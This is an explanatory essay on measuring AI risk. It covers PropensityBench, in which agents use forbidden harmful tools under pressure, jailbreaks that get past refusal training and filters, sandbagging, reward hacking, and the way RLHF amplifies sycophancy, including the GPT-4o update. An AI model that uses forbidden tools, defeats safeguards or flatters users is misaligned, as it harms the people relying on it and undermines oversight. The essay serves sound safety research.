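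Critics of the orthogonality thesis doubt that intelligence and values are so independent. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) discusses an objection from Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who argue that a superintelligent machine could also reason about goals and ethics, and that this would be enough to avert a catastrophe. But an agent that can reflect on its final goal might not do so, or might reflect and keep it. Bostrom adds that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent could be excellent at planning and still lack that understanding.

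*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes two versions of the thesis. Under the strong version, almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment. Under the weak version, each pairing is possible in some environment. The paper's counterexamples apply only to the strong version and rely on environments where an agent has reason to change its own goals.

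A more recent critique, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), argues that evolved intelligence is shaped by values from the start, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. This is a reasonable account of animals, but language models acquire many of their skills in pretraining, before developers train them to refuse anything. *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation of safety, security and privacy, found that models with the same base architecture but different post-training often differed more in safety and usefulness than models from separate families did. Whatever is true of minds in general, developers can already build models that have much the same foundations but behave very differently.

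### A test across twelve models

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, examined whether general capability is related to dangerous behaviour in 12 models. The benchmark covers cybersecurity, biological security, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes an AI copying itself or acquiring resources.

Each scenario gives an agent a job and two tools for doing it, one safe and one harmful. The agent's instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. The researchers made the safe tool return an error every time and told the agent that the underlying system was at fault. The agent must then keep trying, give up, or use the forbidden tool. Both tools are easy to use, so the choice should reflect the model's propensity more than its skill.

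If the agent doesn't use the harmful tool, the researchers increase the pressure by sending up to 12 messages from increasingly senior people. The messages concern one of six themes, such as a deadline, financial losses, a threat to replace the agent, or weaker oversight. The benchmark has 979 scenarios with six versions each, or 5,874 tasks. A model's score is the percentage of tasks in which it uses the harmful tool at any point. The table shows six of the models and the average for all 12.

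| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, tool has a harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost identical rates without pressure, at 3.6% and 3.7%, but under pressure their rates were 12.2% and 77.8%. So even measuring how often a model does something may be a poor guide to how often it will do it in other situations.

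The last column shows the results after the researchers gave the harmful tool a more innocent name. In one scenario, "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" became "enable_direct_log_access_mode". The tool did the same thing and the warning stayed in place, but o4-mini's overall score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Lack of knowledge can't explain these results, because the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time on average when asked whether the harmful tools were allowed.

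Sehwag and colleagues measured general capability using ratings from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies and vote for the better one. The ratings had a correlation of about 0.10 with the benchmark score, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. They describe this as a correlation with safety in one place and with propensity in another. Those correlations would have opposite signs, but the relationship is very weak either way. Two highly rated models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, had very different benchmark scores.

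They conclude that capability is largely decoupled from propensity, but results from 12 models support only a weaker conclusion. With so few models, a measured correlation of 0.10 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.50 to 0.64, so the relationship could be moderately strong. LMArena also measures which replies people prefer, not the best a model can do. And the propensity scores don't estimate how often agents misbehave at work, where the safe option usually functions and nobody sends 12 messages of increasing pressure.

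*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured capability differently, by combining scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. Across 20 models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks. Across 21 models, its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44, so the more capable models tended to behave worse. That correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the group to 40 models. The correlation with resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 across 21 models to 0.34 across 41. Both changes could be due to chance, but the results suggest that capability predicts task completion much better than it predicts good behavior.

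Newer models show a similar pattern on *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of human-rights scenarios that scores capability and avoidance of harm separately. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol was the most capable of the 15 models by more than half a point, but it barely beat the much less capable Kimi-K2.6 on avoiding harm.

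### Propensities might have scaling laws of their own

There could be regular trends within each model family even if the correlation across models from many companies is weak. For example, if sycophancy rose smoothly with model size within a family, a developer could forecast it from size, much as developers forecast loss.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned 13 models on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Larger models' behavior tended to worsen more, with a correlation of 0.67. But size accounted for only 45% of the variation, and the relationship depended mostly on models with more than 200 billion parameters.

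Trends can also reverse. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sycophantic than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, with average scores of 1.94 and 1.71. In the next generation, the Pro models scored slightly lower than Flash, at 1.46 and 1.53. A forecaster who assumed from the older pair that bigger Gemini models are more sycophantic would have ranked the newer models incorrectly.

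The effort it takes to correct a model may follow a scaling law too. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes a separate law for each kind of risk:

effort = a × N^α

Here N is the model's size, and a and α depend on the risk, the correction method and the test. If a developer's safety budget grows in proportion to N, corrections take up a shrinking share of the budget when α is below 1 and eventually exceed it when α is above 1.

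In a pilot study on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Canale estimated α at −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky answers about the model's own dispositions. At these values, a model ten times as large would take 0.89 times the effort to correct for false answers and 3.0 times the effort for dispositions. The estimate for sycophancy was 0.89, or 7.8 times the effort, but the data couldn't show whether α was above or below 1. The study tested only one training recipe for each risk. For false answers and dispositions, effort grew faster among the larger models.

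If such laws hold up, they will make behaviour easier to forecast and safety work easier to plan. But a developer can find a and α only by measuring behaviour and trying to change it, separately for each risk. Model size is an input to the forecast and can't replace those measurements.

### Following instructions is itself a skill

A model can't follow an instruction it doesn't understand. Better models should understand more instructions and apply them more accurately, so control might improve as capability grows. Some evidence from small models supports this. In *aiXamine*, safety improved with size up to about 4 billion parameters, with smaller gains beyond that, perhaps because the smallest models couldn't learn complicated safety rules. Hoscilowicz likewise found that larger Qwen3 models could respond strongly to a short restraining instruction.

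But the ability to follow an instruction is different from the tendency to follow it. In the invented example, B may understand the rule against loopholes and break it anyway. The models tested in PropensityBench correctly identified the forbidden tools and then often used them.

Steerability also varies between traits within a single model. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues told models to adopt a trait at seven levels, from −3 to 3, and calculated the correlation between the requested and measured levels. For GPT-4o, it was 0.97 for answering beyond one's knowledge but 0.60 for introversion. If steerability were just general skill at following instructions, these correlations should have been closer.

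Their results include pairs of real models that resemble those in the invented example. With no instructions about risk, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning version of Qwen3 had almost the same risk aversion, 0.85 and 0.83. The larger model's steering correlation was 0.98, and the smaller model's was 0.41. The smaller model's lower capability does not seem to fully explain this gap, because it could follow the same kind of instruction for another trait, answering beyond its knowledge, where it scored 0.92. The correlations measure how consistently a model moves in the requested direction, so a model that moves only a little can still score highly.

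An intervention can also stop working as models grow. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studied training meant to make a model behave consistently across variations of a prompt. The training reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, but in none of the runs at 70 billion. Against another kind of misbehaviour, it was more effective at the larger size. Many interventions may well give developers more control as models become more capable, but a developer has to check each one on the new model.

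### What inability rules out

One inference from capability to behaviour does work. If a model can't do something under any conditions, it won't do it in use.

The formulas show why. In any situation, the chance of successful harm is again the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt works. The first number is at most 1. The second is at most C, provided that the situation gives the model no more help than the best elicitation did. An average of numbers that are all at most C is also at most C, so

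rate of successful harm ≤ C

Suppose testers try every promising method and only 1 in 1,000 attempts at a cyberattack succeeds. The model will then complete the attack in at most 100 of every 100,000 replies on average, however willing it is and whatever users ask. For a model that succeeds 90% of the time, the same reasoning gives a limit of 90,000 per 100,000, which is too high to be much help. Capability tests can therefore show that a model is safe in some respect if its capability is low, but they can't show that a model is dangerous in practice.

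A model's success rate in ordinary use also sets a lower bound on its capability. If it succeeds at a task in 5% of its replies, its capability must be at least 5%. Steering that leaves a model's abilities unchanged cannot make it produce something beyond them.

The limit applies to each attempt, and attackers can make many. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The limit also covers only successful attempts, but a model that tries to break into a hospital's computers and fails may still crash them.

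Tools can extend what a model can do without any change to its weights. Sehwag and colleagues report that models in their tests often chose dangerous actions that they couldn't have carried out without a harmful tool to do the difficult part. Testing the model alone would have shown that it couldn't take such an action, but that result would no longer apply once someone connected the tool. Safety cases that rely on a model's inability therefore need to consider what the model might later have access to.

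### Both measurements come from replies

Testers can observe only what a model does, not its capability directly. One could therefore argue that a capability score is just another measure of how often a model does something, and that no evidence supports distinguishing capability from behaviour.

Some benchmarks mix what a model can do with what it will do. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks with several steps and scores them on how much of each task they complete. As Wang and colleagues point out, this means a model that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. In their tests, the small Llama 3.1 8B got the best safety score of 18 models, 0.89 out of 1. It also had one of the lowest scores on a test of graduate-level science questions, so it may have scored as safe partly because it wasn't capable enough to complete the harmful tasks.

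Suppose one agent attempts 20% of harmful tasks and always succeeds, while another attempts all of them and succeeds at 20%. Both complete 20% and get the same safety score. If an upgrade then makes each agent succeed at everything it attempts, the first still completes 20% of the tasks, but the second completes all of them.

The remedy is to record attempts and successes separately, as Harding and Sharadin recommend. A driver can use the same speedometer to measure a car's top speed and its average speed on the way to work, but these are different quantities, and measuring the top speed requires pressing the accelerator to the floor. Similarly, testers search for the best prompt and tools to measure what a model can do.

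Capability and steerability are distinct, but they are hard to tell apart when testers can't get a model to try, for example because it always refuses or deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). To measure a dangerous capability, testers must steer the model towards the dangerous task, so poor steerability can make the capability look absent.

### When a forecast is enough

A developer that can accurately forecast a model's behaviour can sometimes protect the public without knowing how to change that behaviour. If it forecasts that the model will use loopholes 40% of the time and considers anything above 5% unacceptable, it can decline to release the model.

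The forecast is enough for that single decision. But B and C would both have a forecast of 40%, so a developer who relied on the forecast alone would reject both and lose the use of C, which meets the 5% limit once the instruction is in place. A developer who tested the instruction would release C with it and keep working on B.

Declining to release a model also works only before launch. If the rate of a bad behavior rises afterward, the company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall published weights. The forecast must be right too. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was far too low, and a release rule that relied on it could have let the model through. Once a model is released, the developer needs either an intervention that works or the ability to take the model out of use.

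## Jailbreaks: why models that refuse a request can still be made to answer it

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose the phishing model refuses a plain request for a phishing email 98% of the time, but writes one 90% of the time when an attacker words the request in a certain way. The model already had this skill before the attack. Refusal training only made the model less likely to use it, mainly for requests like those in the training material.

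Harding and Sharadin relied on indirect evidence that refusal training leaves the ability in place. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, provides more direct evidence. AISI's testers pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests. These jailbreaks reliably produce forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. If refusal training had erased the knowledge, the answers should have been clearly worse. A small loss could still have gone unnoticed, because AISI compared each model with a similar one rather than with the same model before its refusal training.

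Complying with a harmful request doesn't prove that a model can do what was asked, because its answer may be wrong or useless. AISI warns that its compliance figures don't show whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

The existence of a jailbreak is poor evidence of how often a model will misbehave, because that depends on how many people use the jailbreak. If a jailbreak that produces a phishing email 90% of the time is posted on a forum, and its share of messages rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the number of phishing emails it adds rises from 0.09 to 90 per 100,000 replies.

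A jailbreak also shows that refusal training worked only for some inputs. The developer controls the model less reliably than it hoped, and the model has unauthorised steerability, meaning that an outsider can use text alone to make it answer requests it was trained to refuse.

### Rare replies and large numbers

Because a model's replies depend partly on chance, the same query can get a refusal many times and a harmful answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one reply to it shows a certain behaviour. Researchers can estimate this probability by sending the query many times and counting the replies that show the behaviour. A test that collects only one reply per query can't distinguish a query that never works from one that works once in 500 tries, since both will almost always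 get a refusal.

Suppose every query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000. In a test of 1,000 queries, the chance of seeing the behaviour even once is about 1%. Over a million queries, it is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−10) ≈ 99.995%

and the developer should expect about ten cases.

Real queries differ from one another. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that at least one of them draws out the behaviour is

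1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities often account for nearly all of this risk. If 100 of a million queries have an elicitation probability of 1% and the rest have one of 1 in a billion, the 100 will together produce one harmful reply on average, and the other 999,900 will produce 0.001. A random test of 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance of including any of the 100, and even then the model would probably refuse. To estimate the risk after release, the developer therefore has to estimate elicitation probabilities higher than any in the test.

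Jones and colleagues found exceptions, where the total risk could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability, as in the sum above.

### Forecasting the worst query

The 3/n limit uses only the fact that a test produced no failures. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, also use how close each query came to producing one. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the test.
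2. Convert each into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p and separates very small probabilities that would otherwise all sit close to zero.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find S, the share of test queries that score at least that high, and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use. This gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and p = e^(−e^(−ψ)) turns the score back into a probability.

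The result is a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel distribution, log S falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores follow this pattern, then check the forecasts against data.

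In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The score has risen by 0.41 for a tenfold increase in queries. If the scores stay on the same line, each further tenfold increase will add another 0.41.

| Number of queries | Highest score | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
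| 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |

No query in the test worked more than once in 10,000 tries. But the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to work once in 60 tries, so someone who repeated it about 40 times would have an even chance of getting an answer.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. They used small random subsets of the queries as the test and larger ones to represent real use. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest value among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tried, including tests of only 100 queries, 72%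 of the forecasts were that close.

Across all settings, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Since 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. In most of these misses, the forecast and actual probabilities were probably both tiny, because the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

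The researchers compared their straight-line method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

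Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence, which researchers can calculate without generating replies, but an attacker could use any correct answer. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore generated full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted every reply that contained a key term for the substance. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they also correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

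The method can also be applied to risks other than misuse. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts for different jobs and personalities, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between two actions, one of them bad, such as increasing its own power. The method's forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. However, a multiple-choice answer may not match what the model would do as an agent.

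All these forecasts assume that queries in testing and in use come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt. In the experiments, each query was drawn independently at random. A real attacker reads the refusal and changes the next attempt, so they may find a query that works much sooner. A forecast that failures will start at 100,000 queries could therefore be far too high.

The forecasts also depend on the ten highest scores, so a different random test set can change them noticeably. The simulated use was at most 1,000 times larger than the test, whereas a popular product handles billions of queries. Jones and colleagues suggest recalculating the highest elicitation probability from live traffic after release, which would at least pick up changes in what people ask.

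### Finding examples of a rare behaviour

To correct a rare behaviour, or to train a filter that detects it, a developer needs examples as well as a forecast. If the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 replies, the developer has to generate 100,000 replies, on average, to find each example. It is quicker to push the model towards the behaviour, perhaps with a system prompt, and collect the results. But these examples may look nothing like the model's ordinary failures. A model told to swear may swear in every sentence, while its ordinary lapses might be single words in an otherwise polite answer.

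Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, measured this trade-off on a small Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters. They generated 50 million replies to each of 20 real user prompts to collect natural examples for comparison. From these they built 21 tasks around behaviours, such as swearing or using a Chinese character, that occurred in between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 replies. To pass, a method had to produce the behaviour in at least 10% of its replies. The researchers then scored how much of the variety in the natural examples the method covered, and how likely the model would have been to write the method's examples on its own.

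Methods that only changed the prompt or added a steering vector took little compute, but they stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model, while the examples they produced were still far from natural. Fine-tuning the model on natural examples matched them after about a million runs and kept improving, but the developer must first find those examples, which is the work it was trying to avoid. None of the more elaborate training methods from earlier research clearly beat plain fine-tuning. They often failed on the rarest behaviours because they found too few cases to learn from.

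Xun and colleagues conclude that no method they tried is both efficient and faithful. They chose an easy version of the problem, with replies of at most 50 tokens and behaviours that a simple text search can detect. Working instructions for a weapon are much harder to recognise automatically, so the methods will probably do worse on requests for them.

### How long safeguards hold

Attackers look for prompts that work rather than trying them at random, so testers also measure how much effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards. These safeguards include refusal training, filters on requests and replies, and programs that monitor the model's reasoning.

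Early safeguards were weak. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* describes an AISI test of four models in which basic attacks, each repeated five times, got harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases. If the attempts were independent, a 37% success rate per attempt would be enough to reach 90%.

AISI later compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the older system with a publicly known weakness. The newer one took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Once found, the two jailbreaks worked about equally well. The stronger safeguards made the newer system take about 40 times longer to break, but the model could still answer the requests.

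AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, though protection varied with the subject. Xander Davies leads AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, he compares 5 hours of work to get past safeguards against biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some filters cover only one subject, and biological weapons are easier to filter than hacking because fewer people have a harmless reason to ask about them.

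More recent results suggest that protection has spread beyond biology. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies and the red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT at the time. Attackers are improving too, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

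The most systematic recent comparison is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. In July 2026, the researchers ran the same attacks on four models, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and about hacking. They tried 1,000 attacks assembled at random and 500 that experts assembled, and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject. The costs in the table are estimates for an attacker using the random method. The lower limit for the two strongest models comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

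| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The zero success rates are consistent with AISI's finding that it could break every system it tested. By the 3/n rule, no successes in 1,000 random attacks still allows a true success rate of up to 0.3%. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies, which AISI's experts can use. Timm and colleagues present the test as a minimum standard, so failing it is more informative than passing it.

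Success rates depend heavily on how testers attack. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compares single-message attacks with longer conversations on 15 closed models. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.19% of single-message attacks and 11.16% of longer ones succeeded, compared with 2.74% and 24.68% against GPT-5.4. Three Amazon models resisted the longer attacks better. Turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of longer attacks by 45 percentage points, so a company using the model could make it much more or less resistant by changing one setting. Cisco sells security products and has some interest in finding weaknesses, but the large differences between models agree with the results from AISI and FAR.AI.

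The best-protected systems have clearly improved. Basic attacks used to work almost every time, and hundreds of attacks now fail against two leading models. How much they have improved is less certain. The 40-fold figure compares only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. Only one person has to spend the seven hours, because that person can share the jailbreak with others until the developer notices and blocks it. An attacker who can't break Claude Fable 5 can also try another model, such as Grok 4.5.

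None of this protects models with published weights. Users can remove the refusals and filters, and AISI points out that the developer can't fix a weakness in copies people have already downloaded. AISI cites estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. If those estimates are right, even perfect safeguards on a closed model would keep a dangerous ability out of general reach for less than a year, though governments and companies can use that time to prepare.

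A developer of open models could instead try to stop a model from learning the skill. AISI reports early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can do this without much damage to harmless skills, though it isn't clear how well this works in practice.

### Whether more capable models are better protected

A more capable model might be better at recognizing an attacker's pretext. AISI tested this by comparing models' scores on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). This is a correlation of about 0.31, close to the 0.34 that Wang and colleagues found across 41 models. There may be a relationship, but it is too weak to predict how well a particular model will resist attacks.

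AISI attributes most of the differences to how much work developers put into building and testing their defences. A more capable model can even be harder to protect, because it may be able to interpret requests that a weaker monitoring program can't.

Expert attacks had found 10 universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3, but Timm and colleagues found none in the newer Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, the newer model had about as many as its predecessor, or more, and random attacks found more in it overall. The developer may have strengthened the defences for biology alone. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, also had no universal jailbreaks in this test, which fits AISI's explanation that a developer's investment matters more than a model's ability.

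### Anthropic's release pause

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that whether people can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Anthropic found that its classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

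Amodei announced a second delay, separate from the release pause, in the same essay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic also put off training its next-generation model by at least six weeks, to protect the weights from theft and to improve alignment.

A more capable model needs better filters because more of the harmful answers that get past them will work. Suppose the filters let through 1 harmful request in 1,000. If 5% of one model's harmful answers work and 50% of the next model's do, the next model's filters must let through only 1 in 10,000 to keep the number of working answers the same. Four months before Amodei's essay, FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic still judged that its filters weren't good enough for later models.

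## Sycophancy: habits learned from human approval

A user shows a model a phishing email and says it must be from their bank because it has the right logo. A model that can recognise phishing may still agree. Researchers call this sycophancy: telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. While a jailbreak takes some effort from an attacker, sycophancy can mislead someone who only wanted an honest answer.

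A common explanation is that models learn sycophancy from the people who rate their answers. This explanation goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), which found that raters often preferred well-written flattering answers, and that models trained to imitate those raters did too.

### How a slight preference grows

Developers can't ask people to judge every answer a model writes during reinforcement learning, so they train a reward model to stand in for the raters. This is a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. Developers adjust it until its scores fit the raters' choices as closely as possible, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

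P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the same function as in the ability formula. If A is flattering, B is honest and raters choose A 55% of the time, then

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20

With nothing to hold it back, reinforcement learning on these scores would leave the language model giving only the top-scoring answer. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that training maximises

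average reward − τ × KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ gives the probability of each answer before this training and π gives it afterwards. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two are. It is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that the new model gives. The penalty weight τ (tau) sets how much a departure costs. The best solution is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/τ)

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this result to work out when training on human feedback makes a model more sycophantic. With two answers, the odds after training are

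π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/τ)

If the two answers began equally likely and τ is 0.05, the odds of flattery become e^(0.20/0.05), or about 55 to 1. The model flatters 98% of the time, although raters chose the honest answer 45% of the time. Dividing by 0.05 is the same as multiplying by 20, so training raises the raters' odds of 0.55/0.45 to the 20th power. Small changes in the raters' preference therefore change the model's odds greatly. A 52% preference for flattery would give odds of 5 to 1, and a 60% preference more than 3,000 to 1. With τ at 0.2, a 55% preference would give less than 3 to 1.

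The example assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly and that training reaches the best solution. Real reward models learn from limited data, and developers usually combine several rewards and stop training earlier. The result also depends on how often the original model flattered. If it did so only once in 10,000 answers, the same training would raise that to about once in 180.

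A real prompt also has far more than two possible answers, so the average scores may not determine which kind of answer training favours. Suppose honest and flattering answers start out equally common, and every honest answer scores 0.2. Nine in ten flattering answers score 0 and the tenth scores 0.5, for an average of 0.05. Training favours honesty when τ is 1, but when τ is 0.05, the few high-scoring flattering answers make flattery about 40 times as common as honesty.

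Shapira and colleagues checked how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with the reward models. Agreement had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Generating several replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

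### Whether raters are to blame

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined human choices in three public datasets. When one reply agreed with the user more than the other did, raters chose it about 59% of the time in two datasets and 52% in the third. The 55% in the example is therefore a realistic average.

Agreeing with the user is often correct, though, and raters' preference for agreement was frequently strongest when the user's claim was valid. For invalid claims, results varied by dataset. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims on Chatbot Arena, an open site where people vote on replies, the more agreeable reply won 23 percentage points more often than it lost. In Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values, it lost slightly more often than it won. The choice of raters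 and what the developer asks them to judge may therefore matter as much as any general human taste for flattery.

Other evidence suggests that much of the habit appears before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models at each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, every model already scored at least 92% as high as it would after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which involved no human raters.

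This doesn't fully rule out human approval as a cause. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models that had already gone through preference training, so the smaller models may have picked up their habits. Yang and colleagues could not test for that, because how the larger models were trained is secret.

The disagreement also comes partly from confusing two behaviours, leaning towards an answer suggested in the prompt and giving up a correct answer when the user objects. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that base models already lean towards a suggested answer, and lean further if the person suggesting it is a professor. But base models mostly kept their answers when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", whereas post-trained models often dropped theirs. If the user named a wrong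 alternative, post-trained models switched to it between 61% and 100% of the time. In one family of models this weakness was greatest after supervised fine-tuning and preference training reduced it, while in another it grew at every stage.

The formula correctly describes what happens when a reward favours flattery, but it can't show how much of a given model's sycophancy came from that reward. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the rewards for a widely used model and saw the resulting sycophancy within days.

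### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is an early assessment, and the company published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

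Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk for some time. The company trusted the user trial over the testers' impressions.

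The trial was a poor check on this change because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn higher ratings. A model that had learned to flatter would probably do well in the trial.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch.

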